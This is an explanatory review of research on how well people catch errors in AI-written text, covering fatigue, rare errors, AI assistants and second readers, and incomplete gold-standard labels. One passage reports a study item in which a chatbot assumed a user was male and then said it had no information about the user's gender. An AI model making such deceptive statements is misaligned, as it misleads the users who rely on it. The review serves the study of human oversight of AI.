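In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer move in single steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. According to the US National Academies, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the session.

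Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, plots results from three early laboratories. Participants detected about 67% to 85% of targets at first, and their detection rates fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points by the end. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* cites earlier findings that half of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes.

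Mackworth reduced or removed the decline by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so a reminder to stay alert may not help reviewers much either.

### Why do people detect less over time?

Detection may fall because attention becomes depleted, making people worse at telling targets from everything else. Another explanation is that people get bored and miss targets while their minds wander. They may also raise their decision threshold and stop reporting doubtful cases.

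*The vigilance decrement* recounts that See and colleagues combined 42 studies in 1995 and found that people's ability to tell targets from non-targets usually declined over time. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of the newer tasks produce almost no false alarms, which can make a stricter threshold for reporting a target look like a loss of ability.

Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 40 errors in the morning and 16 of 40 in an equally hard text in the afternoon, with no false alarms among 400 correct claims either time. With the usual correction for zero counts, her measured sensitivity (d′) falls from about 3.3 to about 2.8. But she may have become more reluctant to flag claims rather than worse at detecting errors. Greater reluctance would normally reduce false alarms, but she had none in the morning, so these results can't distinguish the two explanations.

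In 1978, Craig analysed 30 published studies and argued that people start out expecting more targets than there are, then raise their threshold for reporting one as they learn the true rate, so they report fewer. Some of the apparent effect of tiredness may therefore come from people learning that targets are rare.

### Do people tire when they check prose?

Mackworth's clock is a weak basis for inferring how well reviewers catch errors in a forty-page report, because the clock's double step was gone in a moment, while a false claim stays on the page for the reviewer to reread. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over time when the signals stay visible.

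Reviewers can also usually work at their own speed. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* describes a large study in real clinics, where experts reading breast scans chose their own pace and rest breaks. Their overall accuracy rose with time on the task, and they raised fewer false alarms. Practice might also help reviewers of text. *Differential effects of prolonged work on performance measures in self-paced speed tests* notes that in sufficiently complex tasks, practice can offset or even outweigh tiredness.

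There is also reason to expect tired reviewers to miss more factual errors. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* reports that finding errors of meaning takes more attention than finding spelling mistakes, and that background noise makes people worse at the first but not the second. If tiredness reduces attention as noise does, a tired reviewer might still catch "recieve" but miss a reference to the wrong pier. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects*, written about cancer doctors' meetings, found that people who had worked on a task for over an hour tended to keep up their speed at the expense of accuracy. If reviewers do the same, letting them set their own pace won't help.

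The most relevant study of people labelling text is *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral and so on. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Two of the three also gave the same label in longer and longer runs, which may mean they were paying less attention.

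Tiredness could explain this, but so could the students' other work, since the seven batches took about ten weeks and the later ones overlapped with tests and assignment deadlines. Agreement was 98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute and 65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The early agreement might have been high partly because the students were working at the same time, and perhaps talking, although they were supposed to work independently. Agreement also doesn't measure whether the labels were correct.

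How much tiredness affects detection is a guess. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tried to include tiredness in a simulation of people labelling data, but the researchers found no published figures for its effect on particular tasks and had to assume a value.

### People miss more targets when targets are rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They were also much quicker to decide that a tool wasn't there when tools were rare.

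This low-prevalence effect occurs in real work too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports that radiologists missed 30% of a set of cancers during routine screening, where cancer is rare. In a later session where half the cases had cancer, six radiologists missed 12% of the same cancers, though the sessions may have differed in other ways. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found that professional training didn't remove the effect in airport staff either.

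Part of the explanation is that a stricter threshold for flagging claims makes sense when errors are rare. Suppose a claim looks odd in a way that is five times as common among false claims as among true ones. If half of all claims are false, this one has an 83% chance of being false. If one in fifty is false, the chance is 9%, and most people would probably not flag it.

People may also miss rare targets because they answer too fast. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people could often correct a miss when they were allowed to change their last answer. This is encouraging for reviewers of text, who can go back. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect of rarity, and neither forcing people to slow down nor having two people search together increased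 detection of rare targets. The only method that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they were right, which also caused more false alarms.

Adding reviewers may not help much if they all expect few errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those on average. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because most of the students tended to be wrong about the same cells.

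### Does rarity hide false statements?

The best evidence from text concerns news headlines. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, showed people either mostly true or mostly false headlines. People who saw mostly true headlines were more likely to mistake a false one for true, while those who saw mostly false headlines were more likely to mistake a true one for false. In both groups, errors on the rarer kind of headline were also faster. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, a preprint on the same idea, also reports a replication with incentives.

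People can judge a headline at a glance from what they already know. A reviewer with the source open has less need to rely on her expectations, so the rarity of errors might have little effect on her verdict, but it could still affect which claims she looks up. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described checking an AI system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. The interviews didn't measure miss rates, but they suggest that people check less when they stop finding mistakes.

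In long reports, errors can be rare among claims but present in almost every document. If 1% of claims are false, a report with 400 claims has four errors on average. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each claim would find herself checking a false one about every five hours. It is unknown whether she would then behave like someone for whom errors are common or someone for whom they are rare.

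### When is a measured catch rate too high for real work?

Researchers often plant errors in half their texts. If only one in fifty real outputs contains an error, these studies could greatly overestimate the share of errors that reviewers catch in practice.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of how large the gap could be. Take a reviewer who judges whether short AI answers contain an error, with a d′ of 2.31, the same as the first reviewer at the start of the report. Suppose she always sets the threshold that gives her the fewest wrong verdicts overall. Her ability is the same in every row:

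| Share of answers with an error | Recall | False alarm rate | Faulty answers in 1,000 | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 12% | 500 | 438 | 62 |
| 10% | 58% | 2% | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 2% | 30% | 0.2% | 20 | 6 | 14 |

If a company applied her recall from the first row to the third, it would expect her to miss two or three faulty answers in 1,000, but she misses 14. This is probably an extreme case. Real reviewers may not adjust their thresholds that far, and they shouldn't if a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

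The last two rows show what could happen as models improve. When the share of faulty answers falls from 10% to 2%, there are a fifth as many faulty answers, but she catches only about a tenth as many. Anyone who relied on her count would think the model had improved twice as much as it had. The better model is still safer to use, because she misses 14 faulty answers instead of 42, but the 58% recall measured on the older model no longer applies.

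Researchers could test whether reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare by having two groups each judge 100 short answers. One group's set would contain 50 faulty answers and the other's only two, which would also appear in the first set. With 50 reviewers per group and the correlation of 0.12 estimated earlier, a recall of 30% on the two shared errors would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The shared errors should appear in the same positions in both sets, so that tiredness affects both groups equally, and late enough for reviewers to have noticed how common errors are.

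The rarity of each kind of error may also matter. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, studied players of a screening game. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people missed more of whichever type was rarer even when the total number of targets stayed the same. So if a study plants mostly wrong dates, reviewers may keep finding those but overlook a rare false claim about what caused an event.

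### Separating tiredness from a difficult last chapter

If reviewers catch fewer errors in the last section of a report, they may be tired or the section may be harder. Here are some invented catch rates for a report that takes four hours to check:

| | Checked in the first hour | Checked in the fourth hour |
|---|---|---|
| Opening section | 60% | 50% |
| Last section | 45% | 35% |

Reviewers who read in order would catch 60% of the errors in the first section and 35% in the last. Working longer would account for 10 points of that 25-point drop, and the difficulty of the last section for the other 15. Researchers can separate the two effects by having reviewers start at different sections, so that each section comes first for some people and last for others. They would need to plant errors throughout the text, with a similar mix of types in each section.

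With separate short texts, researchers can give each reviewer a different random order, which also spreads out the influence of one text on the next. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one person rating texts for subjectivity noticed that a run of very subjective ones made them score the following texts lower.

Varying the order doesn't separate tiredness from practice, because both increase as a reviewer works. To help separate them, researchers could give half the reviewers a half-hour break before the last section and compare their recall with that of reviewers who worked straight through. A break should reduce tiredness without erasing what reviewers have learned, so higher recall after it would suggest that tiredness had lowered detection. The break might also make reviewers more willing to flag claims, so researchers would need to compare false alarms too.

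Organisations can plant errors throughout a job to monitor reviewers as well as to study them. Epping and colleagues tested something similar with 290 people on a website for labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and people learned after each of these whether they had been right. Among the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the share was also 20% among the images with known answers, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When that share was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

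If an organisation planted errors in AI reports and told its reviewers the results, they would probably become more suspicious and catch more of the natural errors too. But the catch rate it measured would apply only while it kept doing this. It would also need to remove every planted error before anyone used the report, including the ones its reviewers had missed.

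## Do warnings, search and AI assistants help reviewers catch more?

Warnings and ready-made search results have each made people slightly better at judging short AI answers. An assistant that gives its own verdict is riskier, because people tend to follow it even when it is wrong. A second reader should catch more errors, though fewer than simple arithmetic suggests. The experiments below used single sentences and short questions, so they are indirect evidence about long reports.

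### Does a warning make people more careful?

Warning reviewers takes almost no effort. It could prompt them to check claims they would otherwise have accepted, or just make them suspicious of everything.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, 419 people each read 18 questions with answers written by ChatGPT, and rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Six answers were correct, six contained a subtle fabrication and six contained an obvious one. For a question about what colour the sun looks from space, the correct answer was white, the subtle fabrication was pale violet and the obvious one was neon green. About half the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

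| Answer | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Slightly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Badly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of both kinds of false answer and had no significant effect on the ratings of correct ones. So it seems to have helped people tell false answers from correct ones, rather than just making them more suspicious. But the effect was small, and even with the warning, people rated the slightly false answers above the middle of the scale on average.

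These ratings don't measure how many errors people would have flagged. If a reviewer flags only the answers she would rate 1 or 2, lowering a false answer from 4 to 3 doesn't change her recall. Two thirds of the answers were false, so the warning was far more apt than it would be on a report with a few errors in 400 claims. Most people finished in about a quarter of an hour, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning still works after several hours. Paid reviewers of an AI report already know that it may contain errors, so a general warning gives them little new information.

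### Search results help more without a verdict

Reviewers spend much of their time looking for evidence to check a claim against. An AI system can find that evidence for them, and it can also provide a verdict on the claim. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these outputs help people and which mislead them.

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence for and against each one, and picks out relevant quotations. It then explains whether the evidence supports each claim and gives a verdict on the sentence. They ran it many times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed with the majority verdict as its confidence score.

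Ten separate groups of people judged sentences from Gemini, Google's chatbot. One group got no help from the fact-checker but could search the web. The others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It judged only 60.5% of these correctly, so they are a hard test of whether people can recognize its mistakes.

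| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus explanation and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row and the fact-checker's own accuracy.

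Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong (the rise from 61.5% to 64.0% was not statistically significant). When people also saw the AI's explanation and verdict, they did best where the AI was right but significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence didn't solve this problem.

Warnings didn't stop people from doing worse when the fact-checker was wrong, either. Jain and colleagues told everyone who used it that it could make mistakes, and repeated the warning beside its output. In a follow-up, they offered double pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the verdict still did worse when it was wrong.

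The accuracy figures in the table combine misses and false alarms, so we can't tell how much of the improvement from search results came from reviewers catching more errors.

Verdicts would also do harm less often on an ordinary mix of sentences, because the 280 hard sentences were about 15% of the full set of 1,918 and the fact-checker was right on about 92% of the rest. Some of the fuller forms of assistance did better than search results and quotations on sentences where the fact-checker was more confident.

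Experienced reviewers may gain less. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of people again after more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the hard sentences, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy overall.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. They may have looked for pages that agreed with the answer and stopped when they found one. The DeepMind fact-checker looked for evidence on both sides, which may be part of why its search results helped.

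In one of the two studies by Recchia and colleagues, showing people arguments for both verdicts improved accuracy where the AI was wrong. But none of the methods they tested had an overall advantage. When Jain and colleagues tried something similar, people did about as well as without help, whether the AI was right or wrong. The two arguments were twice as long as any other form of help, so people may have ignored them.

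### What do people miss when they have an AI assistant?

An AI assistant should raise recall if it points out errors the reviewer would have missed, but it could lower recall if the reviewer stops looking for others.

*AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a recent study in which researchers asked 416 people to catch an AI's mistakes. It reports that participants caught 36.7% alone but only 20.6% with AI help. That seems to be a large fall, but the figures, though real, aren't catch rates in the sense used here.

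For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. Some questions were about facts, while others asked whether a household robot should carry out a task or whether an AI's message was deceptive. People answered either alone or with one of two kinds of AI assistance. In one kind, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers with a reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer from three people as the human answer.

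The 36.7% is the share of the questions Sonnet got wrong that three unassisted people got right. These people never saw Sonnet's answer, so they weren't catching its mistakes. They just happened to know, or work out, something that it didn't. With Sonnet's suggestions in front of them, people got only 20.6% of those questions right. Here is what that means for 1,000 typical questions from the study:

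| | Unassisted | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where Sonnet was right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| Correct where Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| Correct overall | 625 | 617 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people gained nearly as many correct answers where Sonnet was right as they lost where it was wrong. With Gemini, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but it again fell on the questions the model got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

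The same thing could happen to a reviewer's recall. Suppose the first reviewer from the start of the report, who caught 24 of 40 planted errors, gets an assistant that talks her out of six of her catches and six of her eight false alarms:

| | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 40 | 24 | 18 |
| Correct claims accepted, of 400 | 392 | 398 |
| Claims judged correctly, of 440 | 416 | 416 |
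| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Recall | 60% | 45% |

With the assistant, the reviewer misses 22 errors instead of 16, although her accuracy is unchanged. Her d′, which measures how well she tells errors from correct claims, rises slightly from 2.31 to 2.45. She misses more errors because she has become more reluctant to flag anything.

The robot questions show this pattern in real data. When the task was unsafe and the instructions were detailed, people without assistance judged 89.7% of cases correctly. That fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's, so people missed more dangers. Accuracy on safe tasks rose, which means they raised fewer false alarms.

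Shi and colleagues can't be sure that the assistance caused these changes. For each set of questions, they ran the three versions as separate studies with different people, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. The model that people saw also sometimes differed from the one in the comparison. On two sets of questions, the researchers let the models search the web when answering alone but not when assisting people.

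On one of those sets, which consisted of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 percentage points lower with Sonnet's suggestions than without help. People working alone may have looked up the answers, while those given three plausible suggestions may have just picked one, but the researchers don't know who used the internet. If so, this would be a serious problem for reviewing, which mostly involves looking things up.

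People were also bad at choosing between the suggestions, which the researchers shuffled without showing which one Sonnet preferred. On the questions about deceptive messages, Sonnet's preferred answer was sometimes wrong when another suggestion was right. In those cases, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

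In one of these questions, a chatbot had told a user that people like them were less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted people correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet argued for both answers and mentioned the assumption in its argument for the right one, but two of the three assisted people chose the wrong one. The researchers picked this example because the effect was unusually large, but it shows that people can choose a convincing wrong answer even when the right one is beside it.

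Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested earlier versions of the same two kinds of help, with two suggested answers instead of three. Shi and colleagues report that people in that study relied too heavily on the AI's answers when its confidence was low, which is when their own judgement was most needed. Breaking the task into parts helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed on detecting deception. The parts covered what a conversation was about, and nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer could have the same problem if software splits a report into claims and drops the context that makes one of them false.

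AI assistance might help more if reviewers first judged the text themselves. Shi and colleagues suggest having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They didn't test this, but earlier research has found that it can reduce over-reliance on AI. For a long report, a reviewer could mark the errors she finds before seeing what the AI flagged.

### How much does a second reader add?

Suppose two reviewers, working separately, each catch 60% of the errors in a report. If their misses are independent, they both miss 40% × 40% = 16% of the errors, so together they catch 84%. The real figure would be lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch.

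Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each of two reviewers catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then has a recall of 60%. Together they miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall, so they catch 75%. The second reviewer adds 15 percentage points, instead of the 24 they would add if each reviewer had a 60% chance of catching every error.

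More generally, if two equally good reviewers have an average recall of r, and v is the variance in catch rates from one error to another, then

combined recall = 1 − (1 − r)² − v

In the example, catch rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, so v is 0.09 and recall falls from 84% to 75%. With the standard deviation of 25 points assumed earlier for errors in replies to patients, recall would be about 78%. The formula assumes that the reviewers have nothing in common except that they find the same errors hard. If they also trained together or rely on the same source, the gain will be even smaller.

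Choosing a second reviewer with different strengths helps. If the second reviewer caught 30% of the errors that the first found easy and 90% of those the first found hard, the pair would catch 93%, more than two independent reviewers would. An engineer and an accountant would probably review a report on a bridge better than two engineers would.

A second reviewer also raises false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of correct claims and they flag different ones, the pair flags about 4%, or 16 of 400 instead of 8. One reviewer working alone could raise the share of errors she catches from 60% to about 71% by flagging claims more readily, until she also flagged 4% of correct ones. If two reviewers share blind spots and together catch 75% of errors, the pair catches only about four points more than she would. The pair's advantage is larger if both reviewers tend to flag the same correct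 claims, because they then raise fewer false alarms in total.

The number of errors caught also depends on how the reviewers' flags are combined. The figures above count an error as caught if either person flags it. Many studies take a majority vote instead, which improved accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% on the full set of sentences in the study by Jain and colleagues. But a majority vote can discard an error that only one person noticed. With three reviewers and the same mix of easy and hard errors, the majority would catch 97% of the easy ones but only 22% of the hard ones, or about 59% overall, which is no better than one reviewer. A majority vote would nearly eliminate false alarms, so it suits a job where those are the main problem.

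Two reviewers take twice as much time as one, so they should be compared with a single reviewer who has twice as long. In the earlier model, a reviewer with an hour for 80 claims catches 37.5% of the errors, and a second hour would raise that to 55%. Two reviewers with an hour each would catch 61% if they worked independently and each chose at random which claims to check fully, or 64% if they agreed in advance to check different ones. Most of their advantage over a single reviewer with two hours comes from errors that only one of them notices at a glance, so it would almost disappear if both noticed the same ones.

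#### Can an AI be the second reader?

An AI costs much less than another person, and AIs share fewer mistakes with people than with each other. Shi and colleagues measured how closely pairs of judges matched in which questions they got right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The score was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between a model and a group of three unassisted people. Adding more AI judges may not help much. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), combining six AI judges raised a score for distinguishing unsafe and correct actions only from 0.81 to 0.85, because the judges largely made the same mistakes.

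In the study by Shi and colleagues, either Sonnet or the unassisted people had the right answer to 78.0% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The difficulty is knowing whom to believe when they disagree. The researchers tried many automatic rules for choosing between the person and the AI, based on how confident each was, and even the best rules did slightly worse on average than always using the better of the two. (McAleese and colleagues' AI critic also helped people catch more bugs, but the combination didn't outperform the AI alone.)

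Unlike these rules, reviewers can go back to the source whenever they disagree with the AI. That takes extra time and works only if they look at the evidence instead of deferring to the AI's verdict.

The person also has to review the text before consulting the assistant. If two reviewers use the same assistant and it misses a false claim, both are more likely to miss that claim. Their agreement would then look like independent confirmation, although the second reviewer would have added very little.

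## How many errors do gold-standard labels miss?

Gold-standard labels can miss a large share of the errors in a text. Researchers rechecked texts that human labellers had marked as correct in two datasets, and found errors in about a quarter of them in one dataset and about 40% in the other. The texts were summaries and short answers, so this is indirect evidence about long reports. But the errors occurred naturally, and planted-error studies can't cover errors of that kind.

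### An AI proposes errors and a person decides

The first dataset is DeFacto, a collection of articles with short summaries. Labellers marked whether each summary was consistent with its article and explained what was wrong with the inconsistent ones. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* re-examined 1,650 of these summaries, including 500 that labellers had marked as consistent.

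The researchers doubted that more human labelling would uncover many new errors, since people had already labelled the data. They asked GPT-4o to list every fact in a summary that the article didn't support, and to err on the side of listing too many. They told the model that the summary was inconsistent, apparently even for the 500 summaries that labellers had passed. One researcher then checked the suggestions and discarded the wrong ones.

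They confirmed errors in 128 of the 500 summaries. They dropped another 88 because they couldn't decide whether GPT-4o was right. In one dropped case, the summary said the astronaut Chris Hadfield had left the International Space Station, while the article said only that the time had come for his departure. Between 26% and 43% of the 500 summaries could therefore have errors, depending on how many of the 88 do.

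The re-check also found more errors in summaries that labellers had already marked as faulty. One summary of a world title match gave the loser's nationality, which wasn't in the article. In explaining what was wrong, the labeller mentioned a different unsupported detail, followed by "etc." The incomplete list is understandable because DeFacto was built to study how feedback helps to correct summaries, and someone who has found one reason to rewrite a summary doesn't need to list the others.

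### Why 128 of 500 isn't a miss rate

The 128 faulty summaries are 26% of the summaries that labellers passed. The miss rate is the share of faulty summaries that labellers passed, so it also depends on how many faulty ones they caught:

| Faulty summaries caught | Faulty summaries passed | Faulty share of the 500 passed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | 128 | 26% | 10% |
| 128 | 128 | 26% | 50% |
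| 32 | 128 | 26% | 80% |

The first row fits the DeFacto sample if all 1,150 summaries that labellers marked as inconsistent were in fact inconsistent. The other two rows are invented. Even the 10% may not apply to the whole of DeFacto, because the researchers seem to have chosen how many summaries of each kind to include, given the round numbers.

The miss rate is higher for individual errors than for whole summaries, because a labeller can correctly mark a summary as containing an error without finding every error in it. The re-check raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131, so the original labels had missed at least 24% of them. The researchers acknowledge that some errors may still be missing.

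### Errors in answers rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues similarly ran CriticGPT on a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that CriticGPT had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. McAleese and colleagues count hundreds of such errors, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

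When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The fourfold difference doesn't show how many more errors people found with the critic's help, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover flawless-rated answers in general. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, the confirmed problems would be 6% of the total, no more than the second person found alone.

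### What kinds of errors do labellers miss?

*RAGTruth* (2024) is a popular dataset of answers that AI models wrote from supplied documents, with the unsupported passages marked. When two annotators independently reviewed 408 of these answers for a later project, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe that 408-answer project and their own re-check of 2,675 answers. The re-check raised the number of answers labelled faulty by 68% and roughly tripled the number of marked passages. Because it covered the whole set, we can estimate how much the original labellers missed. If the re-check removed few of the old labels, they had missed about 40% of the faulty answers and two thirds of the unsupported passages. By the smaller project's standard, they had missed 90% of the unsupported passages in its 408 answers.

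The two figures for passages differ partly because the projects covered different tasks. The counts also depend on how people divide the text, since one reviewer may mark a whole sentence where another marks three phrases. The reviewers may also have defined hallucination more strictly than the original labellers did. Because people disagree about what counts as a hallucination, *RAGTruth* gave contentious passages extra labels, such as one for information that is true but not in the source. Some of the "missed" errors may be statements that the original labellers had read and considered acceptable.

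Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 passages they added:

| Kind of error | Example | Passages added |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | The source calls Turkey the easiest place to enter Syria from, and the answer calls it a common route | 1,367 |
| Wrong number or logic | An illness affected 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the answer has 100 passengers and 5 crew | 900 |
| Inference stated as fact | The source discusses whether a fraternity could prove financial harm, and the answer says it can't | 621 |
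| Interference from what the model already knows | "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" | 286 |
| Other | | 366 |

More than half of the added passages are generalisations or inferences that go beyond the source. Planted-error studies often swap names, dates and numbers, so they may not measure how well reviewers catch overstatements. Overstatements are also harder to plant with a reliable answer key, because whether one counts as an error is partly a matter of judgement.

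### Does agreement show that the labels are complete?

Labellers can agree with each other and still miss errors, although researchers often treat agreed labels as the truth. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 96 AI-written summaries of short stories. Three freelancers judged every sentence, and their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they missed errors that are obvious once someone points them out. For example, one summary described a man who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, when in the story he is luring a woman to dinner so that he can kill her and eat her heart.

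Reviewers can also agree often because they are all equally inattentive. In an earlier trial, Subbiah and colleagues gave the same summaries to different groups. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% as faithful to the story, Upwork freelancers passed 64%, and the researchers passed 45%. If the researchers were right, 55% of the summaries were faulty, and the Mechanical Turk workers caught at most about one in twenty of those.

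*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports how much more accurate labels are when two annotators agree. Its annotators judged whether the source supported sentences in AI answers. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, that second figure would have been at least 92%, because two people would seldom make the same mistake by chance. The researchers suspect that long source texts made the task difficult.

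Gold-standard labels may miss more errors in text from newer models. In *STORYSUMM*, one of the three freelancers overlooked the error in 6 of the 15 faulty summaries by older models and in 15 of the 20 by newer ones. The newer models summarised different, longer stories, which may explain some of the increase. Even the newer models date from 2024 or earlier.

### What do missing labels do to a detector's score?

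Errors missing from the labels can make a good hallucination detector look bad. Suppose a text contains 100 errors, and a detector finds 90 of them with no false alarms. Its true precision is 100% and its true recall is 90%. If the gold standard includes only 60 of the 100 errors, at least 30 of the detector's correct findings will be counted as false alarms.

Suppose a text contains 100 errors, labellers mark 60 of them, and a detector finds 90 with no false alarms. If the detector and the labellers miss errors independently, the detector finds 90% of the 60 labelled errors, which is 54. The other 36 errors it found count as false alarms because the labellers missed them. Its measured precision is therefore 54/90, or 60%, although its true precision is 100%. Its measured recall is 54/60, or 90%, the same as its true recall.

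When misses are independent, incomplete labels lower the measured precision but leave the measured recall about right. If all 865 passages from the smaller re-check of *RAGTruth* are real errors, a perfect detector scored against the original 86 would have had a measured precision of about 10%.

In practice, detectors and labellers probably both miss subtle errors more often than obvious ones. Here is how the scores of the same detector change with the overlap:

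| Which 10 errors the detector misses | Labelled errors found, of 60 | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only errors the labellers also missed | 60 | 67% | 100% |
| Independent of the labellers' misses | 54 | 60% | 90% |
| Only errors the labellers caught | 50 | 56% | 83% |

In the first row, the detector seems to find everything, because the labels don't include the 10 errors it missed.

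Incomplete labels can also rank a worse detector above a better one. A detector that found exactly the 60 labelled errors would score 100% on both measures, while one that found all 100 errors would have a precision of only 60%. In the answer containing the sentence about Turkey, the original labels marked no errors, and neither did Lettuce, one of the detectors that Yu and colleagues tested. Lettuce was therefore scored as correct on that answer, while a detector that flagged the overstatement would have scored lower. A detector trained on incomplete labels may also learn to ignore the kinds of error they miss.

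Labellers also sometimes mark correct text as faulty. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) re-checked samples from four datasets and found that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, including some of this kind. For example, labellers had rejected the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" even though the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016. With the labels corrected, AI models scored up to 15% higher.

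### Can we trust a re-check that uses AI?

All of these re-checks except the 408-answer project clearly relied on AI to suggest errors or to choose which labels to review. Such a re-check can find only errors that the AI can notice, and the AI's suggestions may persuade people to confirm errors that aren't there.

GPT-4o tends to miss details in a summary that are true but aren't in the article. After the DeFacto re-check, the researchers tested GPT-4o against the new labels and examined 150 of the errors it missed. In 102 of them, the summary had added a true detail, such as the name of an asteroid. When the researchers replaced true additions with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88% of the false ones. It probably also failed to flag some true additions during the re-check, although it was prompted to list as much as possible. These omissions matter mainly if the labels are meant to measure faithfulness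 to the article rather than factuality.

The new labels could also favour detectors that resemble the AI behind them. On the DeFacto summaries, GPT-4o still scored below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But *RT4CHART*, the detector that Yu and colleagues built, caught 92% of the faulty answers under their own labels and only 72% in the smaller re-check of *RAGTruth*. Even on the two kinds of task that both re-checks covered, it caught 83% to 89% under their labels. The two sets contain different answers, so the gap may be a coincidence.

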